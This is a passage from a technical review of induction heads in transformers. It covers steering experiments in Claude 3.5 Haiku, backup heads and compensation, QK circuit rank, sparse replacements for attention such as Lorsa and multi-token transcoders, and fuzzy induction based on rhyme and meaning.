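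$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + (c-1)\, a_g(j)\; x_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_g$$

The intervention affects where a steered head attends without directly changing what it would copy from each position. A frozen-attention graph predicts no effect, because $c$ enters only through the attention score.

Removing the features stopped the copying completely, and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the model needed the match to produce "Sally". The replacement answers also suggest that the intervention was fairly specific, because the model still used the final "Aunt" to predict a suitable kind of name but could no longer identify which name the text had used.

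Matching on names in general was apparently not enough to produce the copying. "Sally" is the only personal name in the prompt, so a head could have located it from the features that mark it as a name, without any information about aunts. The intervention left those features in place, yet the copying stopped.

However, Kamath and colleagues describe the intervention both as removing the features and as steering negatively, which can have different effects. In the toy circuit, removing the matching feature ($c = 0$) only lowers the attention weight on "Sally" to 0.2, the same as every other position. Reversing it ($c = -1$) lowers the score from 6 to −4 and the weight to about 0.002, well below the other positions. A reversed feature could also cancel out the search for any name. If the copying stopped only at negative values, the experiment would still show that these features can control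 the match, but it would be weaker evidence that the search for any name is insufficient.

The experiment tested only the later stage, so the attributions are still the only evidence that matching names with titles is what brings "Aunt" to the "Sally" position.

### Why so many heads?

The smallest induction circuit has one head that makes the match, but the researchers had to steer up to a tenth of the model's heads, perhaps partly because many heads copy "Sally" at the same time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found that copying in GPT-2 Small involves many more heads than its five known induction heads. Fixing the outputs of those five at their average values removed 60.8% of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens. Doing the same to a group of 30 heads that includes these five removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30. Wang attributes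 the difference to redundancy, though some of the other 25 heads could instead be supplying the induction heads with information.

A second reason, Kamath and colleagues suspect, is that other heads respond to the intervention. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. They call this the "hydra head" effect, after a finding in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023). In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. For example, when they disrupted layer 18, layer 20 partly made up for it, while most other attention layers hardly changed.

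To test this in Haiku, Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering. They then got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. Freezing prevents only changes in attention, so some of the unsteered heads must have been changing their attention to preserve the copying. Heads that had been copying "Sally" all along don't explain the difference, because they do so with or without freezing.

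A made-up example shows how this affects the count. Suppose that ten equally strong heads each add 1 to the logit for "Sally", and that the model switches to another name once that logit has fallen by 3. If the other heads can't respond, steering three heads is enough. If they offset 60% of each loss, steering each head lowers the logit by only 0.4, so it takes eight. With equally strong heads, if preventing the response cuts the number needed by more than half, the response had been offsetting more than half of the loss. In Haiku the share offset could be lower, because the extra heads were probably weaker than the ones with the highest loadings.

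The closest parallel is *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the heads that supply the right name in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. They also looked for backups to induction heads in eight other models. Their method beat random selection in all eight models, but it beat taking the next-ranked induction heads in only five.

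Some heads lower the logit of a word that the model is about to predict, and they find that word by attending to its earlier occurrence. Such heads could also explain the result in Haiku. If Haiku has them, they would reduce the logit of "Sally" on the original prompt. Once steering makes "Sally" less likely, they would attend to it less and stop suppressing it. Freezing their attention would keep the suppression in place, so steering fewer heads would be enough. The freezing experiment can't distinguish this from backup heads that start to copy. Telling them apart would require checking whether the responding heads attend to "Sally" more or less than before, and whether they raise or lower its logit.

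Both kinds of response occur in other models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the ten most important name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups don't switch on when something breaks. They gradually varied the signal from upstream heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit. Of the ten downstream heads they could affect, seven contributed more as the signal weakened, in a roughly linear way. A backup that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some threshold, then contribute more. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, too, the backups were contributing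 0.57 logits before anyone removed the main heads, so as a group they were not really dormant.

The amount of compensation varies a lot between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up the entire loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, made up only about a quarter. The task and intervention were different, but the result is a reason not to assume that other models would compensate as much as Haiku apparently does.

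### Two matches at once

In another version of the prompt, the relative is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku predicts "Sue". Here Kamath and colleagues found a token match and a category match side by side. Query-side "Mary" features pair with key-side features for the token after "Mary", as in literal induction. Independently, "name of aunt/uncle" features on the query side pair with "name of aunt/uncle" features on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. With invented numbers, the contributions to the attention score might look like this:

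| Query side | Key side: "token after 'Mary'" | Key side: "name of aunt/uncle" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of aunt/uncle" | 0 | 2 |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that this matrix has a rank of at least 2. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, so each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column:

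$$\begin{pmatrix} p_1 r_1 & p_1 r_2 \\ p_2 r_1 & p_2 r_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two cross terms, $p_1 r_2$ and $p_2 r_1$, then have the same product as the two main terms. If the main terms are 3 and 2, the cross terms must multiply to 6, so at least one has a size of about 2.4 or more. Two strong matches with weak cross terms therefore require a rank of at least 2.

A rank-1 QK circuit would reduce each position to a single number before comparing it with another. "Mary" at the end of the prompt would then raise attention to every aunt's name, whether or not that name followed "Mary". With two separate comparisons, each match adds to the score only where it applies. If the text also mentioned an "Aunt Jane" and a neighbour called "Mary Smith", the score from the final "Mary" would be 2 at "Jane", 3 at "Smith" and 5 at "Sue". Softmax over these three positions alone gives weights of about 0.04,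 0.11 and 0.84, which favours "Sue" more strongly than either match would by itself.

A minimum rank of 2 is low for an attention head. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the match in induction as having rank N, since a head that matches arbitrary tokens has to compare them in many directions. In the boxes task that Lee and colleagues studied, matching an object's identity took nine or ten dimensions. The important part of the "Mary Sue" result is that the token match and the category match contribute separately. The result doesn't show whether a single head makes both matches, because two heads that make one match each would give the same matrix when their scores are added.

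Kamath and colleagues call even the two-match picture "a dramatic oversimplification". Several other kinds of pairs contributed. In one, a query-side bias interacts with general name features on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the current token.

### Rival names and other prompts

The "Aunt Sally" result supports the main idea of the two-head account in a commercial model. Earlier heads move information about "Aunt" to the next position, later heads use it in their keys, and the copying stops without the resulting feature. This is K-composition, with some processing between the earlier and later heads. Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence about the role of induction heads in large models, so a direct test of the match is an advance, even though it covers only one prompt.

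The result also fits earlier signs that the minimal circuit leaves out many of the inputs to the matching step. In the small model studied in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the missing inputs were mainly other encodings of the current token and a few earlier tokens. In Haiku, the missing inputs include categories that a model would have to learn from many texts, such as the names of relatives.

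The prompt doesn't test what Haiku does with more than one candidate. If the text mentioned "Aunt Sally" and then "Uncle Bob", a feature for the names of aunts and uncles would presumably be active on both names. The category match could not distinguish them, so the model would need something more specific, like the token match it uses for "Mary". With "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Molly", even an exact token match would produce a tie.

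Induction heads in another model break such ties in different ways. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and compared heads in one layer. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one about equally to all of them. When the researchers scrambled the words in the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

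A harder test used three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times in random order, so the same word had different successors in different versions. One head at first spread its attention across all the versions, but after three repetitions it attended mainly to successors from the matching one, so it must have been using more than the current word. If Haiku has a similar mix of heads, there may be no single rule for choosing between two aunts, and the answer could depend on which heads have the most influence on that prompt.

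Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do on a given prompt and don't expect them to play only that role elsewhere. Luger and colleagues' later work on the same model supports this caution. They found that a head's behaviour across many texts rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The "Aunt Sally" experiment shows that Haiku can use a category match to copy a name and that the copying depends on this match on this prompt, but not how often Haiku copies this way. Ordinary English has many categories to match on, and a prompt about an aunt is an especially easy case. Running the same analysis on a repeated string of random tokens, where no word has a title or a family role, would show whether these heads can also match on tokens alone or whether other heads do that.

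## Replacing attention with sparse parts

Kamath and colleagues had to change attention scores in up to a tenth of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads to stop it from copying "Sally". If one function is spread across that many heads, explaining them one at a time may be the wrong approach. A single head can also have several functions. One head that Luger and colleagues studied in Haiku joins the two halves of a year and the pieces of long words, and links each newline to an earlier one.

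In attention superposition, several heads share one behaviour, and each head takes part in several behaviours. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites a purpose-built model in which two heads carry five separate behaviours, so superposition is possible. It is less clear how common it is in language models.

If attention heads are poor units, researchers can try to learn better ones, as they did for neurons with transcoders. The main attempts differ most in where their attention patterns come from.

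| Method | What it learns | Attention pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention-output autoencoder | Features of what an attention layer writes | The model's own |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features, and a mix of heads to move each one | A mix of the model's own |
| QK diagonalization | Pairs of query and key features | Rebuilt from the pairs |
| Lorsa | Thousands of small heads that each move one direction | Computed by new QK circuits |
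| Sparse post-training | A modified model with few active connections | The modified model's own |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple parts that sum to the weight matrices | Computed from those parts |

### Features for what attention writes

The simplest method trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. Leaving out the bias, a feature's input is then a sum over heads and positions:

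$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(e_f \cdot W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j\big)$$

Here $e_f$ is the feature's encoder vector. In the toy text "Aunt Sally left . Aunt", a "say Sally" feature at the last "Aunt" would trace back to the "Sally" position and to the heads that attended there. The attention weight is again a recorded number, so the trace still leaves out the match that produced it.

Jermyn and colleagues found that these autoencoders learn readable induction features. They added the features to transcoder graphs, which showed the layer where each piece of information moved. This helped less than they had hoped, because one could often guess the new features from the original graph. The features also have no fixed connection to particular heads, since each head's share of a feature changes from prompt to prompt.

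Multi-token transcoders give each feature its own fixed mix of heads. An encoder computes the feature's activation $a_f(j)$ at every source position. A weighted mix of the layer's attention patterns carries it to other positions, where a decoder vector $d_f$ writes the result:

$$\hat h_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \lambda_{fh} A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(j)$$

The weights $\lambda_{fh}$ form the feature's head-loading vector. Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings for one edge on one prompt, but a multi-token transcoder learns these weights once and uses them on every text. The weights can be negative. Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and nobody has worked out why.

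Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders of this kind with 100,000 features, each on a single layer of an 18-layer model. Some features clearly performed induction. They relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical head-loading vectors. One would expect this of a copying circuit, because a feature that carries "Sally" and one that carries "Molly" both move information from a word that followed an earlier match, so they can use the same heads. Grouping features by head loading also picked out a cluster for induction in code, one that probably helps to predict delimiters, and one that tracks position within a sentence.

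Jermyn and colleagues used the same setup to test for attention superposition by training a restricted version in which each feature could travel through only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. If each behaviour had its own head, the restriction should have made very little difference. The researchers treat this as moderate evidence for superposition, which seems about right, since choosing a single head for each feature may also be harder to train than a smooth mix.

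Behaviours may span layers too. Layers 4 and 10 of the model had the clearest induction heads, so the researchers trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of both layers. At the same error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. The researchers consider this significant evidence for representations that cross layers. However, the residual stream carries many features from layer 4 to layer 10 unchanged, so the value vectors could overlap even if the heads in the two layers attended for different reasons.

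### Learning the match itself

Multi-token transcoders inherit the model's attention patterns, so they can't explain why "Sally" got the attention. For this, Jermyn and colleagues turned to a method they call QK diagonalization. One encoder converts a head's queries into features and another converts its keys. Each query feature then interacts with exactly one key feature:

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_f \alpha_f(q_i)\,\beta_f(k_j)$$

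Training applies softmax to these scores and penalises differences from the head's real attention pattern. Further penalties keep most features inactive. With 100 active features on each side, this method gives at most 100 terms, compared with 10,000 in QK attribution.

In almost every variant tested, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding more features did not change this. In single-head experiments, most of the other features never became active. In whole-layer experiments, they became active but cancelled out, because half raised attention scores and half lowered them.

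Many of the induction features did more than match identical tokens. Some matched on surnames, some on syllables within words starting with C or K, and some on words for directions. The small number of features may partly explain this. In this format, matching identical tokens requires either a separate pair of features for every token in the vocabulary, such as "current token is 'Aunt'" and "previous token was 'Aunt'", or a code in which each token activates several pairs. There were only a thousand pairs for tens of thousands of tokens, so most tokens couldn't have their own pair.

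The reconstruction was also rather poor, and it was hard to get the normalised error in the attention pattern down to 0.25 with a reasonably small number of active features. The thousand features are therefore what simple pairs capture most easily, and the remaining error could include much literal matching. Jermyn and colleagues suspect the pairs are too simple, because each compares only one direction with one other. They have moved on to features that compare several directions at once.

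### Thousands of heads that each move one thing

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, replaces the whole attention layer. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed it, trains thousands of small heads, or units, to predict the layer's output from its input. A unit $u$ reads one direction, $w_v^u$, and writes one direction, $w_o^u$:

$$z_i^u = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^u\, (w_v^u \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat h_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z_i^u\, w_o^u$$

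Lorsa learns its own QK circuit, which produces the pattern $A^u$. At each position, only the $K$ units with the largest activations $z$ contribute to the output. In each layer of the language model Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces 12 heads with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active at a time. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads with about 32,000 units, 128 of them active at a time. In both cases the replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

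Ideally, each unit would have its own one-dimensional QK circuit, but performance dropped badly when these circuits had fewer dimensions than the originals. The circuits therefore keep the full dimension, and units share them to save parameters. In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each QK circuit, which leaves 96 different attention patterns per layer.

One of the units specialises in copying "you". Its developers traced what each part responds to:

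| Part of the unit | What it uses |
| --- | --- |
| Query | "Current token is X", for words such as "with", "thank" or "do" |
| Key | "Previous token is X", and "current token is 'you'" |
| Value | "Current token is 'you'" or "'your'" |
| Output | Activates a "say 'you'" feature and raises the logits of several "you" tokens |

After "Thank you for coming. Thank", the unit finds the "you" that followed the first "Thank" and promotes it as the next word. If the text had begun "Thank God for coming", the QK circuit might find "God" just as easily. But the value vector would read little from that word, so the unit should stay inactive and other units would do the copying.

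Heads 0 and 7 in layer 5 of the original model, both induction heads, contribute almost equally to this unit. Studying either head alone would show about half of the "you" behaviour, mixed with whatever else that head copies. About a quarter of all the units draw on several of the original heads in this way. This is useful evidence for attention superposition, although most units are not spread across heads like this.

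The key-side features for "you" don't fit the standard account, in which the attended word has almost no effect on the match. Haiku's heads showed something similar when matching any name. But the "you" unit shares its QK circuit with 63 others, which would also attend more to "you" if the word itself raised the score, so the circuit can't be as specialised as this one unit's description suggests.

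Lorsa found many other induction units in Pythia-160M, including units for last names, the token "ve", abbreviations and Italian text. The ICLR 2026 version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds "subtoken induction heads", which work on characters instead of whole tokens. The heads that Elhage and colleagues saw linking "R" to " Ralph" in a one-layer model may be an early example of these.

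An autoencoder trained on the same layer is only a weakly independent check on Lorsa, because the two methods tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens and in similar directions. In both, most of the features or units never become active. Lorsa can also predict the right output with the wrong attention pattern, because its training compares only outputs. This is a serious gap for induction, where the pattern is what needs explaining. Checking the pattern would require comparing Lorsa's patterns with the model's, or editing the key-side features in the original model and seeing whether its attention moves.

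### Graphs with nodes for attention

A readable induction unit is only the second half of the circuit. The first half is an earlier head that copies information about the preceding token to the position of "Sally". The 2025 version of the Lorsa paper reported that early attempts to find units linked by Q- or K-composition had failed.

The ICLR version reports more success with a toy transformer in which sparse parts replace every layer. One-dimensional outputs make K-composition simple to write down. If a first-layer unit $u$ writes $z_j^u\, w_o^u$ at position $j$, and a feature $f$ is active at the query position $i$, the two together add

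$$a_f(i)\; z_j^u\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, w_o^u$$

to a second-layer attention score. This is a feature pair of the kind that QK attribution lists, but the key-side part also has a known origin. In the toy text, a first-layer unit that shifts "Aunt" forward would be active at "Sally" and could supply the 5 points of score that make the match. Its own activation is a sum over earlier positions, so one can follow it back to the first "Aunt". A frozen-attention graph contains that step only as a dead end, which pruning removes.

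The developers' induction graph for a two-layer model relies on this kind of link and shows that a fully sparse replacement can represent the whole mechanism. It is a weak test of whether the method scales to larger models, because Elhage and colleagues had already worked out the main steps of induction from the weights of a two-layer model.

The Qwen3-1.7B graphs that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026 are also of this type. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls the underlying system a complete replacement model because Lorsa units replace the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLPs. In the graphs, triangles mark Lorsa units and circles mark transcoder features.

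Selecting a triangle opens two lists of what contributed most to its attention score. One ranks single features by their total contribution, and the other ranks pairs of a query feature and a key feature. For induction, the list of pairs is the important one, because totals don't show which features matched each other.

These lists explain Lorsa's attention scores, so their value depends on how closely its QK circuits follow the model's. OpenMOSS's documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends starting training from the model's own query and key weights. Its example for Qwen3-1.7B has 16 QK circuits for 65,536 one-dimensional outputs, or 4,096 per circuit. With those settings, Lorsa would probably stay close to the original heads and mainly distinguish the different things they copy. The explanation of a match would then be more likely to hold for the real model,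 but Lorsa would do less to separate behaviours that share a head.

### Making the model itself sparser

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* takes a different approach, which is to retrain the model until its attention is simple enough to trace. The method adds a gate $G_{ij}$, which is either 0 or 1, to every pair of positions in every head:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad P(G_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

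Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss at a target value. The gates act after softmax, so the remaining attention weights don't have to sum to one. An induction head that finds no match can therefore close all its gates and move no information, instead of attending to the first token.

The researchers retrained GPT-2 with a target loss of 3.50 (the original's was 3.48) and OLMo-7B with a target of 2.29 (the original's was 2.25). Only 0.22% of the possible connections between positions stayed active in GPT-2, and 0.44% in OLMo. A typical head in the sparse GPT-2 therefore moves nothing from most positions.

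In the induction test, the prompt gave GPT-2 a string of letters ending in "ZS", then repeated it up to "Z", and the model had to supply the "S". Heads were ranked by how much each one mattered by itself, then added in that order until the set explained 90% of the model's preference for the right letter. This took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. The 9 heads also had cleaner patterns, in which each token attends to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

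Induction would produce that pattern, but it isn't the only mechanism that would. When a prompt repeats a string exactly once, every match lies the same number of tokens back, so a head that always looked back that far, whatever the tokens were, would produce the same pattern. Repeating the string after a gap of a different length would distinguish the two mechanisms.

The gain for attribution graphs is easier to interpret. The sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads per edge and 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (individual connections between two positions in one head). Because a closed gate contributes exactly zero, the researchers could skip most of the calculations, which cut the time per graph from hours to minutes.

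Having so few connections left also made it practical to study why the heads attend where they do. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the researchers measured which features influenced the queries and keys of the five heads that carried most of the effect of "large" on the answer "small". Features for bracketed words mostly determined the queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" determined the keys. They report that this agrees with Kamath and colleagues' finding for a similar prompt in an ordinary model.

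These explanations describe the sparse model and may not hold for the original. Similar loss doesn't imply similar mechanisms, and the drop from 61 heads to 9 suggests that retraining reorganised the copying, so it doesn't show that the other 52 heads in the original did nothing. This matters less if people plan to use the sparse model itself, but then the method has to keep working as models grow. So far the graph results cover only GPT-2, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B was too expensive.

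### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to study attention to recent tokens, splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts without altering the model. The method trains these parts so that each token needs only a few of them and removing any combination of the others doesn't change the output. The attention formula, including softmax, stays the same.

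*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) tried an earlier form of the method on induction. The researchers trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. Every sequence ended with a special token that had already appeared once, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it. This requires moving information from the special token to its successor, then from the successor to the end of the sequence. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the decomposition identified the induction heads. But because the model had only one head per layer, the experiment couldn't test whether the method handles behaviours that several heads share.

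Bushnaq and colleagues tested that on a small four-layer language model, using a version that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Their decomposition has about 10,000 working parts, of which an average position needs 205. Most query and key parts have weight in every head of their layer. For example, the query-key pair behind attention to recent tokens works in several heads.

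They also asked what information those heads move. The strongest previous-token head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others attend to it less strongly. Weak evidence suggests that their OV circuits read from mostly different parts of the residual stream. If so, the heads all attend to the previous token but move mostly different information from it. This would complicate the first step of induction, because no single head would pass on everything about the previous token.

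The work does not extend to an induction circuit in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet studied interactions between parts in different attention layers, such as K-composition. Their attribution graphs also rely on gradients, which they warn can mislead when softmax is nearly flat, as it is in the toy example.

One of their experiments is a reason to be careful with small circuits of any kind. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts left on, the probability was 0.895, so the six parts look like a full explanation. But when an optimiser switched the supposedly irrelevant parts partly back on in the worst combination it could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a graph of 150 parts, it stayed much higher, at 0.443. Neither the nine heads that copy letters in the sparse GPT-2 nor Lorsa's induction units have been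 tested this way. The decomposition itself also has limits here, because a longer search let the optimiser find removals that ruined the model's output.

### One copying rule or many units?

People normally describe an induction head with one rule, "copy whatever followed the earlier match." Lorsa replaces this rule with separate units for "you", "ve", last names, Italian and so on. The list of units doesn't show that the model can copy a token it has never seen in that context, which is the ability that makes induction interesting. Pythia-160M also has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while Lorsa has about 6,000 units per layer, too few to give each token its own. Rare tokens must either share units or end up in the reconstruction error.

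Jermyn and colleagues worked out a way to avoid the split. Before multi-token transcoders, they tried replacing an attention layer with many heads whose outputs could have any number of dimensions, and added a penalty for complexity to each head:

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_*\; \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ of a matrix $W$ is the sum of its singular values. For a circuit that uses $n$ directions with a strength of 1 each, the norm is $n$.

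With $\beta = 0.75$, for example, the penalty favours separating unrelated rules but keeping an induction head whole. For two unrelated rules that each link one particular earlier token to one particular prediction, the penalty is $(2 \times 2)^{0.75} \approx 2.8$ in a single head and $1 + 1 = 2$ in separate heads. For an induction head that matches in 100 directions and copies in 100 directions, the penalty is $(100 \times 100)^{0.75} = 1{,}000$. Splitting it into 100 heads that each copy one direction raises the penalty to $100 \times 100^{0.75} \approx 3{,}160$, because every head has to repeat the whole match.

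The researchers found some heads that appeared to perform induction, but the results were messy and they couldn't get the training to work well. They think the idea is probably sound and the engineering is difficult.

Their later results weaken the case for a sharp distinction between broad copying and narrow rules. When they grouped transcoder features by head loading, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law. Two distinct kinds of behaviour should have given many small clusters for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. An autoencoder trained on two layers gave similar results. Induction behaviours may come in every width, from moving a single direction to moving a large part of the residual stream, in which case any fixed width would be wrong for some of them.

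Because each Lorsa unit has a one-dimensional output, its activity is a single number. Researchers can rank texts by that number, split it exactly into contributions from earlier positions, and use the unit as a node in a graph. Automatic scoring suggests that the units are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, with no clear difference in the other 15.

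The single rule, "copies whatever came next", can also overstate what a head does. *Induction in Both Directions* checked one head and found that it reliably copied only a minority of tokens. A list of narrower units could show which tokens a head copies well, which the single rule leaves out.

One could also learn narrow parts and then group the ones that work together. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering step for this, though they rarely needed it to interpret their parts. Lorsa's units already come in groups that share a QK circuit and so attend to the same positions. The units in a group often do related things, but in some groups Lorsa's developers could see no connection in meaning, so a shared QK circuit isn't enough to show that units belong to one behaviour.

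## Fuzzy induction: matching on sound, meaning or list position

In fuzzy induction, the current token only has to share a property with an earlier one, such as sound, meaning or position in a list. The head then attends to the token that followed the earlier one. Literal induction works the same way but requires the two matching tokens to be identical.

One can get fuzzy induction by changing a single term in the simplified attention score that Gibson and colleagues derived for literal induction. Write $p(t)$ for the relevant property of token $t$. The score becomes

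$$s_{ij} = \beta \sum_{m<j} A^{(1)}_{jm}\, [\,p(t_m) = p(t_i)\,]$$

If $p(t)$ is the token itself, this is the literal formula. If $p(t)$ is the token's vowel sound, "gleam" matches "dream". A token shares every property with itself, so a head that matches on $p(t)$ can also copy exact repetitions.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes a different kind of approximate match. It shows that a two-layer induction circuit can compare several recent tokens with each earlier stretch of text, and give exponentially more weight to stretches that match in more positions. The phrase "my old Aunt" would partly match "my dear Aunt". But the circuit still compares exact tokens, so "gleam" and "dream" would count as different.

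### Translation and pattern matching

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported fuzzy matches in their 40-layer model. They gave the model the same sentence in English, French and German. As it read the later versions, one head attended to the earlier words whose meaning came next. The head's attention jumped around where the languages order their words differently.

In a test of another head, each line of a synthetic list had a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a colon and a number for that combination. For example, "June lion" and "March fish" were both type 0, and "purple snake" was type 2. From the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines. After "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", also a month and an animal, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word with the current line.

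Both heads also passed the test for literal induction on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The heads may run one general algorithm that has literal copying as a special case, much as translating English into English is just copying. Or a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and do more abstract things when it reads what earlier layers have computed. The researchers couldn't test either idea in a model with MLPs.

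*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes "semantic induction heads", which attend to one word and raise the logit of a related word from earlier in the text. In a text about "a nice pen", such a head might attend to "pen" and promote "nice". In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the researchers found between 5 and 15 heads for each of seven relations, such as "part of" and "used for". They didn't measure whether the current token resembles whatever came before the attended word. The abstraction is therefore in what the head writes, and despite the heads' name, the results provide little evidence about fuzzy matching.

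### A line break after "gleam"

Luger and colleagues used QK attribution to examine fuzzy matching by an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a text that activated the head strongly. Some of the matching was literal. From the end of "I'm", the head attended to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm". But its strongest attention came from "gleam", which had not occurred before. From both tokens of "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream".

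The researchers then split the head's attention score and its output into features, starting from the second token of "gleam":

| Part of the head | Literal induction | The "gleam" head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | "Current token is X" | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | "Token after X" | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | "Current token is Y" | "Current token is a line break" |
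| Output | "Say Y" | "Say a line break" |

The last two rows follow the same pattern in both columns, so Luger and colleagues conclude that the fuzziness is entirely in the QK circuit. Once the head has attended to the line break, the head copies that token like any other induction head.

The head uses the rhyme as evidence that the line is over. It doesn't help the model choose "gleam", which is already in the text. The query feature already includes "at the end of a line", so the model must have some expectation of a line break before this head adds to it. Luger and colleagues don't report switching the match off, so it's unclear how much the prediction depends on it.

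A line break has no sound of its own, so some earlier component must have written the sound of "dream" there. A previous-token head does this job in the standard circuit. Luger and colleagues didn't trace this step in Haiku, but there is a close parallel in Gemma-3-27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how that model prepares to rhyme and found three heads that attend from the line break almost exclusively to the last word before it, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers also replaced the outputs of five heads at the line break with outputs from a text with a different rhyme. This shifted the model's rhymes about three quarters as much as replacing the whole residual stream there at the best layer.

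Luger and colleagues found other fuzzy heads in Haiku that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms (such as "aunt" and "uncle"), or items in the same position in different lists. After such a match, literally copying the word that followed the earlier item would often be good enough. In the made-up text "The hot tap sticks. The cold", an antonym head would match "cold" with "hot" and copy "tap", a sensible next word.

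### Literal heads early, fuzzy heads later

Haiku has induction heads throughout its layers. Luger and colleagues found that those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. An obvious explanation is that a head can match only on properties that earlier layers have computed.

Matching on sound could in principle happen in an early layer, though, because a word's embedding already seems to encode its sounds. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read a word's sounds from its embedding in Llama-3.2-1B, before any layer had run. The probe got the sounds right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% for a probe trained on random embeddings. They also changed a word's embedding by subtracting the direction for its vowel and adding the direction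 for another. As they made the change larger, the model tended to switch to rhymes with the new vowel. The "at the end of a line" condition in the "gleam" head probably needs more layers, since it depends on the surrounding text.

The trend in Haiku also doesn't fit all of the older examples. In the 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found their literal copying head in layer 21 and their translation head in layer 7. These are only two heads, and the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they don't establish a trend. But the pattern in Haiku also comes from inspecting heads, without a fuzziness score to plot against depth.

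### What token-based scores miss

The prefix-matching score includes only attention to tokens that followed an exact match. For $N$ query positions, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, [\,t_{j-1} = t_i\,]$$

Luger and colleagues calculate the score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. At "gleam", the bracket is zero for the line break after "dream", so the head's strongest attention adds nothing to the score.

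A head that does fuzzy matching can still get a high prefix-matching score if it also copies literally. The translation and pattern-matching heads scored 0.85 and 0.94, while the literal copying head scored 0.75. The score identified the first two heads but did not show that their matching was fuzzy.

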